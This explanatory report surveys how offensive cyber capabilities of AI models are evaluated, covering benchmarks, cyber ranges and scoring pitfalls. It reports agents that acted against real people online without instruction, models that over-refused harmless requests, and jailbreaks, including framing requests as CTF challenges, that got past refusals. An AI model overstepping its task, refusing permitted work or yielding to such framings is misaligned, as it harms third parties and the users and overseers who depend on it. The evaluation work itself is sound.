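# Measuring whether AI models can execute full cyberattacks in sandboxed environments

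## What these tests measure and why they are run

Offensive cyber evaluations test how much of a cyberattack an artificial intelligence (AI) model can carry out. In the most demanding tests, evaluators give a language model a computer with security tools, name a target inside an isolated network, and record whether the model breaks in. Earlier tests asked the model to describe an attack or write part of one, and evaluators graded the text by hand or with a marking scheme. Completing an attack takes different skills from describing one, so a model that can correctly explain how intruders steal passwords may still get stuck on the second machine it reaches.

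The isolated environment, called a sandbox, lets code run without reaching other systems. Evaluators usually use it to test an agent, a model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs this loop and supplies the tools, the memory of earlier steps and the standing instructions. A run is one complete attempt at a task, starting from a fresh copy of the environment. Each run has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write, counted in tokens (short pieces of words). In The Last Ones, a simulated company network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a run could use up to 100 million tokens, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and the agent had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. A score therefore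 depends on the scaffold and budget as well as the model, and the same model can do better or worse when evaluators change either.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker usually starts by finding out which machines are reachable, what software they run, and who works there. The next step, which security professionals call initial access, is getting in, for example through a software flaw or with a stolen password. An ordinary account seldom gives access to anything valuable, so the attacker then tries to gain administrator privileges. The attacker uses those privileges, or passwords found along the way, to move between machines until reaching one that holds what the attacker is after. The last step is to carry out the goal of the attack, such as copying data out or destroying systems.

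Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used a more formal division, the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the attack code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (keeping a remote line to the compromised machine) and actions on objectives. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real attacks to find which stages required the most time, money or skill from attackers. They found that existing tests covered the exploitation of vulnerabilities extensively but did little to cover reconnaissance, evading detection or keeping access once inside, although models showed significant potential in all of these.

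The length of the sequence matters as much as its parts. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which its builders grouped into nine milestones that they score separately. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time, with no retries and no step affecting another, would finish about 19% of its runs. Real agents do get retries, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a high score on single skills need not carry over to a whole attack.

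### Five kinds of evidence

A claim that a model "can hack" may be based on anything from a quiz to the takeover of a simulated company. These tests differ in how much of an attack the model has to carry out itself.

The weakest evidence comes from knowledge questions. Evaluators ask the model about protocols, known flaws or the purpose of a tool, and mark its answers against a key. These tests are cheap and quick to repeat on a new model, but they don't test whether the model can apply what it knows. Many of the answers are also in textbooks, so a model that gets them right adds little to what an attacker could look up.

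Attack scripts graded by an expert reader are somewhat better evidence, since the model has at least produced something an attacker might use. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) said that human grading was still the fastest way to assess malware written by models, especially because a model can choose among so many techniques. A reader can see whether the approach makes sense but can only guess whether the code works, because a script that looks expert can fail at its first line on a real machine and a clumsy one can succeed.

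Evaluators can replace that guess with an observation by running the script on a prepared machine and checking its effect. CyberGym sets a task of this sort, in which the model has to produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability in real software. It is one of the benchmarks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published that February. Such tests still leave most of the intrusion untested. The model is given the target and the flaw, and an attacker who makes a program misbehave needs further steps to take control of the machine. If the evaluators accept only one finished script, the model also cannot read an error message and fix its work.

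The usual way to test an agent against a single target is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Ghanem called these challenges practical because a computer can grade an attempt by comparing two strings. He also found Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level CTF tasks, useful because public challenges come with solving times from human competitors. But people publish solutions to public challenges online, and those solutions may be in a model's training data. Rodriguez and colleagues guarded against this by using 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs.

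Ghanem lists many things that CTF challenges leave out. Most run on Linux servers, whereas companies also run Windows. Every machine can usually reach every other, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. False trails are rare, and so is the defensive monitoring that a real intruder would have to avoid. CTFs also vary enormously in difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level competition, but solved nothing in the professional PlaidCTF. A model's skills can also be uneven. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 100% on the contractor's single-skill challenges in network attack and 52% on those in evasion. An average over all such tasks would hide the stage at which an attack is most likely to fail.

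The strongest of the five kinds of evidence comes from testing agents in a cyber range, a sandbox that imitates a network of several machines and is built for practising or testing attacks and defence. The agent has to connect the stages of an attack itself. For example, a document on one machine may explain the layout of another part of the network, and a promising weakness may lead nowhere. Ranges still leave gaps. AISI's ranges begin at initial access, so they don't test whether an agent can, for example, trick an employee into giving up a password. Its earlier ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in April 2026, would succeed against well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models were the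 first to solve a hardened range, in results that AISI published on 1 December 2026.

Failure in a range is harder to interpret than failure in a puzzle. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The result therefore gave little information about its skill with the industrial part. This is a good reason to keep narrow tests alongside the broad ones. AISI also runs 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

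### How AISI's tests changed

AISI, a government organisation founded in 2023, has moved from chat-based questions to CTF challenges and then to multi-step simulations. Graded question-and-answer tests were common when it started, but Ghanem said it chose early on to focus on automated challenges, partly because it often had only a short time to learn as much as it could about a new model before release. It commissioned its own CTF challenges before adapting public ones because it believed it knew better than a competition organiser which risks it wanted to model. By February 2025, it was putting most of its work on automated challenges into ranges.

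Later models did better on each set of tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In it, the success rate on apprentice-level tasks (those for a person with less than a year's experience) rises from under 9% in late 2023 to an average of 50% for the best models. Ranges were still hard for models at that point. AISI published results for the first three flags of a nine-flag range, and models had low success rates on all but the easiest.

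The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that AI systems could not reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. That success rate is still not reliable, but a test that one model sometimes finishes gives evaluators very different information from one that no model can finish. AISI now expected that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and it planned harder ones.

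### Who runs the tests and who uses the results

Laboratories test their own models before release. Government institutes such as AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States test models from several laboratories. Contractors supply challenges, as Pattern Labs did for Google DeepMind, or carry out whole assessments, as Irregular does. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build its hardened range. University researchers have produced several of the public benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym.

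Laboratories use these results most directly to decide what to do with a new model. OpenAI compares its models with capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 to guide what the company would do as capabilities grew. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra's cyber results put it in a class for which OpenAI required additional safeguards before release.

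Governments face a different decision when a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. The developer can't recall the model after release, and users can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so what the model can do matters more than what its developer permits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Moonshot AI model whose weights the company planned to release by 27 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models, both at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and at attacking The Last Ones.

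Organisations that have to defend themselves are a third audience. After the hardened-range result, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged them to take services off the internet if they did not need to be there, and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. His advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, came with a warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also conceded that none of it was new. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a security team cannot tell what to fix from a high score on a puzzle. They propose measuring how far AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack, so that defenders can see where attackers would gain most.

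### Capability, compliance and unprompted behaviour

Discussions of these tests often conflate three questions: whether the model can carry out an attack, whether it will do so when a user asks, and whether it will do so when nobody has asked. In its chapter on loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes between a model's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and the environment in which people deploy it.

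To find out what a model can do, evaluators instruct it to attack and remove anything that would limit its performance, including its cyber safeguards. These are the refusal training and classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous use) that stop a deployed model from helping with attacks. AISI, a trusted testing partner, can switch off a developer's classifiers. The resulting score is an estimate of the model's ability and may be too low, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might have raised it. A member of the public who made the same request in the commercial product might be refused.

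A separate test, run with the safeguards on, measures whether the model complies when asked. Some of these tests use jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards by phrasing or arranging a request in a particular way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate doesn't measure how well Astra would attack if it complied. It also depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI tried, and a patient attacker can keep trying others. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of malicious requests in every system it had tested. This is a strong reason to measure capability without safeguards, even in models that usually refuse.

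The third question is whether a model takes actions outside its task. OpenAI reports that, on its own tests, Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows why evaluators test for this. It covers one evaluation in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a cyber range, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people or organisations without being told to. The agents had no specific instruction to avoid social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access. In some runs a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its intended limits, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. How often a model acts outside its task will therefore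 depend partly on how carefully evaluators write their instructions.

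## Testing attack scripts by running them

Early benchmarks mostly judged attack scripts by reading them. The main example is Meta's CyberSecEval, first released in December 2023. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code requests, describes it as the longest-running suite of cybersecurity tests for language models. CyberSecEval originally tested whether a model would help with attacks by having a second model read the answers and judge whether they would be useful to an attacker.

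### How CyberSecEval judged answers

In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) built requests from sentence fragments written by security engineers. Each request combined an opening (such as "As a security analyst"), a context, and a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The team joined the fragments in every possible combination and used a language model to vary the wording, producing 1,000 requests, 100 in each of ten categories, from reconnaissance to copying data out.

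The model under test answered each request three times. A pattern matcher first checked each answer for the usual wording of a refusal. If it found none, Llama-70b-chat wrote a commentary on what the answer would mean for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b used the answer and the commentary to decide whether the answer was malicious. The score was the share of all answers judged malicious. Nobody ran any code, and written guidance could count as malicious just as a script could.

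The seven models in the study complied with 52% of requests on average (53% elsewhere in the paper). Models from the Code Llama family, which specialise in programming, complied more often than the general Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that this was because the Code Llama models were better at coding and had perhaps received less safety training. The score could not distinguish between these explanations because it counted both refusals and useless answers as "benign".

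The same problem affects the comparison with the next version. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) found that average compliance had fallen to 28% and that direct refusals had become more common. They took this as a sign that developers were training their models to refuse, since models without such training seldom turn down technical requests. That is plausible, but they had also changed the set of models. Either way, the fall doesn't mean that the newer models were worse at writing attack code.

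### What a judge's accuracy means

To check the 2023 procedure, Bhatt and colleagues inspected 465 randomly chosen answers by hand. The procedure had a precision of 94%, meaning that human readers agreed with 94% of its judgments that an answer was helpful to an attacker. Its recall was 84%, meaning that it found 84% of the answers the readers considered helpful. Both figures measure agreement with people who had read the same text and, like the procedure, had not run the code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* also notes that the 2023 release gives no figure for inter-rater reliability (how far different readers agree).

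Expert review of attack scripts can give very different figures from running them. Suppose a model writes 100 scripts and an expert finds 60 of them convincing. When evaluators run all 100, only 18 work, including 15 of the expert's 60.

| Invented example | Works when run | Fails when run | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader finds it convincing | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Reader does not find it convincing | 3 | 37 | 40 |
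| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The reader's precision is 25% (15/60), and the recall is 83% (15/18). Someone who relied on the reader alone would put the model's success rate at 60%, more than three times the real 18%. The reader's judgments still help in choosing which scripts to run first, because convincing scripts work 25% of the time and unconvincing ones only 7.5% of the time (3/40).

Suppose a judge model replaces the expert and agrees with the expert's "convincing" verdicts 94% of the time, as CyberSecEval's procedure did with its readers. If their disagreements are unrelated to whether a script works, about 24% of the scripts that the judge accepts will work (0.94 × 25% + 0.06 × 7.5%). A judge can therefore agree closely with human readers and still be wrong about roughly three of every four scripts it accepts.

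Research on ordinary programming suggests that judge models make this kind of mistake. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), judges were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people. When a judge accepted a faulty function, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that it had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the task description explicitly required. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges' scores correlated fairly well with human scores, though disagreements varied by task. Neither paper gives an error rate for attack scripts. I expect those to be harder to judge, because whether an attack works can depend on the exact version and settings of a target that the judge never sees.

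### One script, from request to verdict

In another invented test, a server runs a program with a known flaw that lets an outsider read a protected file. The evaluators want to know whether a model can write a script that uses this flaw.

The evaluators first put a random string in the file and decide to count the script as successful only if it returns that string. Deciding this in advance stops them from passing a script that does something impressive but different. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of whether models write secure code, likewise defines the effect of each attack it uses as a test before the evaluation begins. The request to the model gives the server's address, names the flaw, and lists the programming language and software packages available.

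The model replies with a script, usually surrounded by explanation. The test software extracts the code and saves it without corrections. If an evaluator fixed even a small mistake, the result would reflect the evaluator's skill as well as the model's.

Next, the software starts fresh copies of the attacking machine and the server, with a new random string in the file, and confirms that the server responds to ordinary requests. It doesn't reuse the old machines because an earlier script might have left the file open to everyone or crashed the server. The software then runs the new script under a time limit and records its output and any errors.

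A separate program compares what the script retrieved with the string in the file. It ignores messages such as "attack successful", since a script can print them even if the attack fails. For an attack meant to change the target, for example by creating an account, the program would check for the account on the server itself.

The attack succeeds if the strings match and fails if the script runs properly but returns nothing useful. If the server breaks down before the script reaches it, the evaluators should record no verdict and repeat the run, as *A.S.E 2.0* does after infrastructure failures.

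Evaluators also need to check that the test passes a script known to work and fails one that does nothing. In a separate part of CyberSecEval 2, which asked models to exploit small vulnerable programs, Bhatt and colleagues made sure that working solutions existed. A generator created most of the programs at random, each with an input that triggered the flaw. Random generation also made it unlikely that a model had seen the answer in training. The model had to supply its own input and earned points for what that input did. In one type of test, it got half a point for overwriting an area of memory and a full point for writing the required value. Most models did not fully solve these puzzles, though those with better general coding ability scored higher.

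### Running attacks in a simulated network

Few benchmarks in 2024 ran a whole attack. In *SecCodePLT*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2024) complained that existing tests measured how well a model could suggest attacks more than how well it could produce executable ones. They set up five servers to imitate a small online shop and its attacker: the attacker's machine, an employee's Windows computer, a web server, an internal server that held the database password, and the database. They put a well-known vulnerability in the web server and designed a second route of attack through a phishing email to the employee.

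They divided the attack into five stages, each with its own check:

- For reconnaissance, the model had to output the web addresses and parameters through which an attacker could reach the vulnerability.
- For initial access, it had to run a harmless command on the web server.
- For command and control, it had to get from the employee's computer to the internal server.
- For discovery, it had to connect to the database.
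- For collection, it had to output the customer data.

Four of these checks require the model to reach something on the network. The model can pass the first check just by writing correct text, so that check is closer to a knowledge question.

Yang and colleagues ran the model's commands and gave it the results, for up to 40 rounds. The model could see an error and try again, as an agent does, so this tested more than a single script. They made 50 attempts at each stage with three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They dropped two other open models, which could not follow the instructions for the more complex stages.

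They also ran the attack from start to finish, 500 times per model, moving to a new stage only when the previous one had succeeded. No attempt completed all five stages. GPT-4o completed an average of 0.68 stages, Claude 0.6 and Llama 0.1. The paper's main text instead reports a low rate of complete attacks for GPT-4o, but the appendix is more convincing because it gives the number of attempts. With no success in 500 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.6% for those models with those prompts. The result is now mainly of historical interest because later models have completed much longer attacks in AISI's ranges.

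Running the commands doesn't guarantee that anyone checks their effect. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (July 2024), Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues let Llama 3 models execute commands from one virtual machine against another, a Windows server, in 85 runs. Every attempt at exploitation failed. Three judge models decided by consensus which challenges had been completed, and by that measure Llama 3 70B completed over half of the low-sophistication ones. Both results can be right, since simple challenges such as finding machines on a network don't require a break-in. But the judge models based their decisions on a record of the run, when a program could have inspected the server.

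The more recent *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests models acting as attackers on a stage that earlier benchmarks neglected: installation and persistence, or planting malicious software on a target and keeping access to it. It runs the tasks in sandboxes and scores them by deterministic rules, so the same outcome always gets the same score. It also repeats the trials and uses pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

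### How an execution test can go wrong

A sound script will fail if it needs a software package that the test machine doesn't have. An attacker who got the same error might install the package in a minute, so counting the script as a failure would understate how much the model had helped. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the model which software they had already installed, which ports it could use, and what version of the server software it was attacking. But this information also spares the model some of the reconnaissance an attacker would have to do. Evaluators could instead record the failure, install the missing package, run the script again unchanged, and report both results. Too short a time limit can also cause a slow but working script to be counted as a failure.

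The opposite mistake is to pass a poor script because the target is too easy. In the setup printed in SecCodePLT, the web server's database account has the same very common word as its user name and password. A model could guess the password, although the designers intended it to find the stored copy. The customer table contains only one invented name. Generating random passwords and records for each run would make a lucky guess very unlikely. Evaluators can also run the script against a copy of the server without the vulnerability. If the script still succeeds, it isn't exploiting the flaw they meant to test.

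A model can even pass some checks by doing nothing. Yang and colleagues found that, in CyberSecEval's separate test of secure coding, GPT-4o scored almost 100% for avoiding a weak method of generating random numbers, but its code didn't generate any random numbers. An attack test would have the same defect if its check was "the server has stopped responding" and the server had never started.

*A.S.E 2.0* guards against this by requiring a program to build and pass ordinary functional tests before its resistance to attack counts, so code that rejects every input fails. Validating the benchmark's 145 tasks led to stronger functional tests for six and more stable start-up scripts for three. The benchmark's verdicts also agreed with the results of manual exploitation. Attack benchmarks need at least as much checking, because a few broken targets can make a model look more or less capable than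 it is.

### Counting refusals apart from failures

Even a perfect target can't show what a model would have done on the requests it refused. In another invented example, two models each receive 100 requests. The first refuses 80, fails at 10 and succeeds at 10. The second refuses none, fails at 90 and succeeds at 10. Both succeed on 10% of requests, but the first succeeds in 50% of its attempts and the second in 10%.

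The first model's ability on the full set could be anywhere from 10%, if the refused scripts would all have failed, to 90%, if they would all have worked. Its 50% success rate on attempts could overstate that ability if it accepted only the requests that looked harmless and those were also the easiest. Evaluators should therefore publish the numbers of successes, failures and refusals, and give the success rate both for all requests and for attempts alone.

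Yang and colleagues did record the three outcomes separately, and their results show why this matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 94% of the initial-access trials and 90% of the command-and-control trials, while GPT-4o refused 8% and 10%. With 50 trials per stage, Claude made only three attempts at initial access and five at command and control, compared with 46 and 45 by GPT-4o. Claude made far too few attempts to compare the two models' abilities at those stages. Their success rates were similar on the stages that seemed less dangerous, where refusals were not the main difference.

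Refusals also affect how to interpret the 500 attempts at the whole attack. If Claude refused initial access about as often in these attempts as in the separate trials, most of its attempts would have ended at that stage regardless of its ability. GPT-4o seldom refused, so its score of zero is better evidence of inability. Yang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o posed a significantly higher risk than Claude in helping attackers. That is reasonable for the models as they were available at the time and for that style of request, but it concerns the models' willingness to help rather than their ability.

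Of the four wordings of the request that were tested, including two intended to get around refusals, presenting the task as a CTF challenge worked best at both sensitive stages.

SecCodePLT detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can both flag answers that aren't refusals and miss ones that are. A model that reports that it "cannot" connect to a server may have tried and failed. A model may also in effect refuse by supplying a useless script, without using any of the keywords. Evaluators should read a sample of the answers classed as refusals and a sample of the rest to see how often these errors happen.

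Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 in their phishing test so that the effects of safety training would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. Outside evaluators often can't get such a version, in which case they should report that the model's ability is uncertain.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found that leading models had high compliance rates but only moderate accuracy on realistic requests for cybersecurity help. A test that measured only compliance would have overstated how useful those models were to an attacker.

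### When judging the text is enough

Text judging is still used for good practical reasons. When Bhatt and colleagues tested whether models would misuse a code interpreter (a tool that lets a chatbot run code), they chose to have a judge inspect the code without running it. They wanted to avoid the security risks of live code, make the tests easier for others to use, and keep the cost down. Text judging also makes it easier to cover many kinds of attack. CyberSecEval's 1,000 requests cover ten categories of attack with no target machines, while SecCodePLT needed five servers for five stages of one attack.

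For some questions, such as whether a model refuses a request, the text is also the right thing to measure. CyberSecEval 2 introduced a false refusal rate, the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline but harmless requests in the test, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. A developer could learn from this, without running any scripts, that safety training had made CodeLlama-70B much less useful to defenders.

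Meta kept both the attack-compliance and the false-refusal tests in CyberSecEval 4. The UK AI Security Institute has a version of the suite for its own testing software, and the documentation for that version, *CyberSecEval 4*, describes the same two-step judging of attack requests, with refusals still automatically classed as benign. This method is an acceptable way to measure how often a model gives harmful answers, but a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.

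Reading the output is also enough when the text itself is the harm. In one CyberSecEval 2 test, the model has a secret word and instructions not to reveal it, and the judge only needs to check whether the word appears in the answer. Phishing emails are harder to judge because their effect depends on people. Wan and colleagues had one model play the victim and another grade the persuasion. The grades correlated strongly with those of human evaluators (r = 0.89), but there were only four evaluators, they rated conversations from just ten test cases, and nobody tested whether a real employee would have opened the attachment.

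Better sorting of requests could help evaluators decide which scripts to run. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) contains 1,554 requests with consensus labels that separate requests for executable weapons from requests for security knowledge. Only answers to the first kind need to be tested on a target machine. A reader can narrow these down further by picking out the scripts that look convincing, but will miss some that work. In the example of 100 scripts, running only the 60 convincing ones would avoid 40 runs and miss 3 of the 18 working scripts. Evaluators could roughly estimate how many they were missing by also running a random sample of the other 40.

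## Agents set against a single target

An agent can correct a misspelt file name with one more command, while the same mistake can ruin a script that evaluators run only once. An agent can also learn about the target as it works, so evaluators don't have to describe everything in advance. Its score therefore depends on both the quality of the model's first idea and how well the model diagnoses failures and changes course.

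Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, wrote the agent's loop as three operations that repeat at every step *t*:

- **Act:** rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). The model reads its memory, m, and writes a response, r, which contains an action, a (usually a command).
- **Execute:** sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The test software carries out the action, which can change the state of the environment, s, and produces an observation, o (usually the command's output).
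- **Update:** mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The software adds the response and the observation to the memory.

The environment lasts for the whole run, so a file the agent writes at step 3 is still there at step 10. The agent's memory can be much shorter. In Cybench, the agent had 15 steps for a whole task and saw only its original instructions and its last three responses and outputs, so each response included a plan and a log of what it had already tried.

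### One puzzle, step by step

In an invented CTF puzzle, an agent must find a flag hidden in a file called holiday.jpg. The agent assumes that the file is a photograph and runs a command to read any text stored with the picture. The command returns an error because the file is not an image.

The agent revises its plan and checks the file type. The file is a compressed archive with a misleading name. The agent unpacks it and finds one line of scrambled letters. The punctuation matches the flag format given in the instruction, which suggests that only the letters have changed. The agent tries shifting every letter back by the same number of places, gets a readable string on the third attempt, and submits it. A program compares the string with the stored flag and records a success.

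The two failed shifts and the wrong first guess don't lower the score. *InterCode* (2023) shows GPT-4 working the same way on a harder puzzle, using each command's output to choose the next command until it could submit the flag.

### Building and resetting the target

In one Cybench task, the target is a website protected by a password and one-time codes. Zhang and colleagues put the website in one container (an isolated software environment) and the agent in another, which ran Kali Linux. A private network connected the two. The agent had a copy of the website's source code with a dummy string in place of the flag. It could study the code for weaknesses, but it had to attack the running website to get the real flag.

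Many old CTF challenges no longer start, or can't be solved once they do. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a solution script for every task and ran the scripts automatically to confirm that the tasks still worked. They also added a probe to check that each server was reachable.

To reset a target, evaluators discard the used containers and start new ones from the same saved image. If they rebuild that image a year later, newer versions of its software packages may change how the vulnerability behaves. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) prevented this by fixing every package to the version available on the original date. Agents could alter and rebuild a working copy of the target, but the grader ran each attack on separate copies that they couldn't change.

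### Puzzles and human solving times

InterCode-CTF contains 100 tasks from the high-school competition picoCTF. Each consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. The tasks are easy. According to Zhang and colleagues, InterCode's creators took 3.5 minutes on average to solve one.

NYU CTF Bench uses university-level challenges from 2017 to 2023. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) gives success rates of 13.5% for the scaffold EnIGMA and 19.0% for D-CIPHER, and attributes the improvement to D-CIPHER dividing the work among three agents. But *CTFusion* (2026) found EnIGMA ahead of D-CIPHER with the models it tested, so the advantage probably depends on the model or the settings. GPT-4.1 had the highest average of any model in that comparison, at 16.94%.

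The models did worse in live competitions, although their ranking stayed the same. *CTFusion* concludes that fixed benchmarks substantially inflate success rates. Models may have seen solutions to the older challenges in training, though the new challenges may also be harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from NYU CTF Bench, where Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored nothing on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

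Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. An agent succeeds if it submits the flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands. Zhang and colleagues also split each task into subtasks with their own questions and answers. For the website with one-time codes, the agent first had to name the file containing the password, then the file containing the flaw, and so on up to the flag. The launch results for three of the eight models, with one attempt per task, were:

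| Model | Whole tasks solved without guidance | Flags found when guided by subtasks | Average share of subtasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

One task is worth 2.5 percentage points in the first two columns, so the models are only one to three tasks apart. The third column shows partial progress that the first two don't, since o1-preview answered almost half of the subtasks but found only four flags. However, a model can get a subtask wrong and still find the flag, as GPT-4o did on the website task when it named the wrong file for the flaw.

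Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve the challenge in competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. First-solve time gives the score a human reference point, but the first team to solve a challenge is much faster than a typical one, and competitions attract teams of different strengths.

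Those scores are now out of date. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI built its advanced tasks with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. The tasks include developing exploits for memory flaws and unpacking disguised malware.

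Digital Watch reported a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The gap between the top two is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so it is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better model. Their lead over the other two models is better evidence of a real difference.

### Reproducing real vulnerabilities

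Some benchmarks use flaws that developers accidentally introduced into real software and have since fixed, rather than weaknesses planted by puzzle designers. CVE-Bench, for example, uses publicly catalogued flaws in web applications. Lee and Brumley report that the best agents could exploit the flaws in up to 13% of its tasks.

*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent is given the source code and a description of a flaw, and must trigger the flaw. At launch, the best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded about 20% of the time. The work also uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete repairs, so the skill it measures is useful outside the test. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 vulnerabilities and requires the agent to discover the flaw, reproduce it and write a repair.

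ExploitGym is a follow-up to CyberGym. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must run its own code on the target, not just crash it, and use that access to retrieve a flag. A judge model must also decide that the agent exploited the intended vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results with a two-hour limit and several standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags, 15 of them through the intended vulnerability.

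Mythos Preview's success rate is 17% under the strict rule and 25% if every flag counts. The strict rule is better for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but a real attacker would accept any way in. In a test on 18 known vulnerabilities, Anthropic also used a rule that needs no judge. The exploit had to read a random secret from a protected file on the vulnerable version of the software and fail to read it on the repaired version.

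### Grading an exploit in stages

A single pass or fail doesn't show where an agent got stuck. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a task in which it had to find a piece of information, complete other steps, and then use the information. Checkpoints showed that in many runs the model never found the information, although its failures looked like forgetting. It found the information in 95.4% of runs when given a hint about how to talk to the different services on the target, compared with 65.5% when given a message of the same length that contained no help. The same hint lowered that share for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so evaluators can't assume that a new model fails for the same reason as the old one.

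Lee and Brumley built this kind of detail into ExploitBench. It uses 41 repaired vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. For each one, the agent receives the vulnerable source code and the repair, which reveals where the flaw was. It then has 300 turns to earn up to 16 flags, which here are separate capabilities rather than hidden strings. The flags fall into five tiers:

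- The lowest tier requires the agent to make V8 run the flawed code.
- The next requires it to trigger the flaw, so that the vulnerable and repaired versions behave differently.
- In the middle tier, the agent must gain control over memory inside a barrier that V8 places around web pages' data.
- The fourth tier requires access to memory beyond that barrier, or knowledge of where the program keeps things in it.
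- At the top, the agent must redirect the program and then run code of its own choosing.

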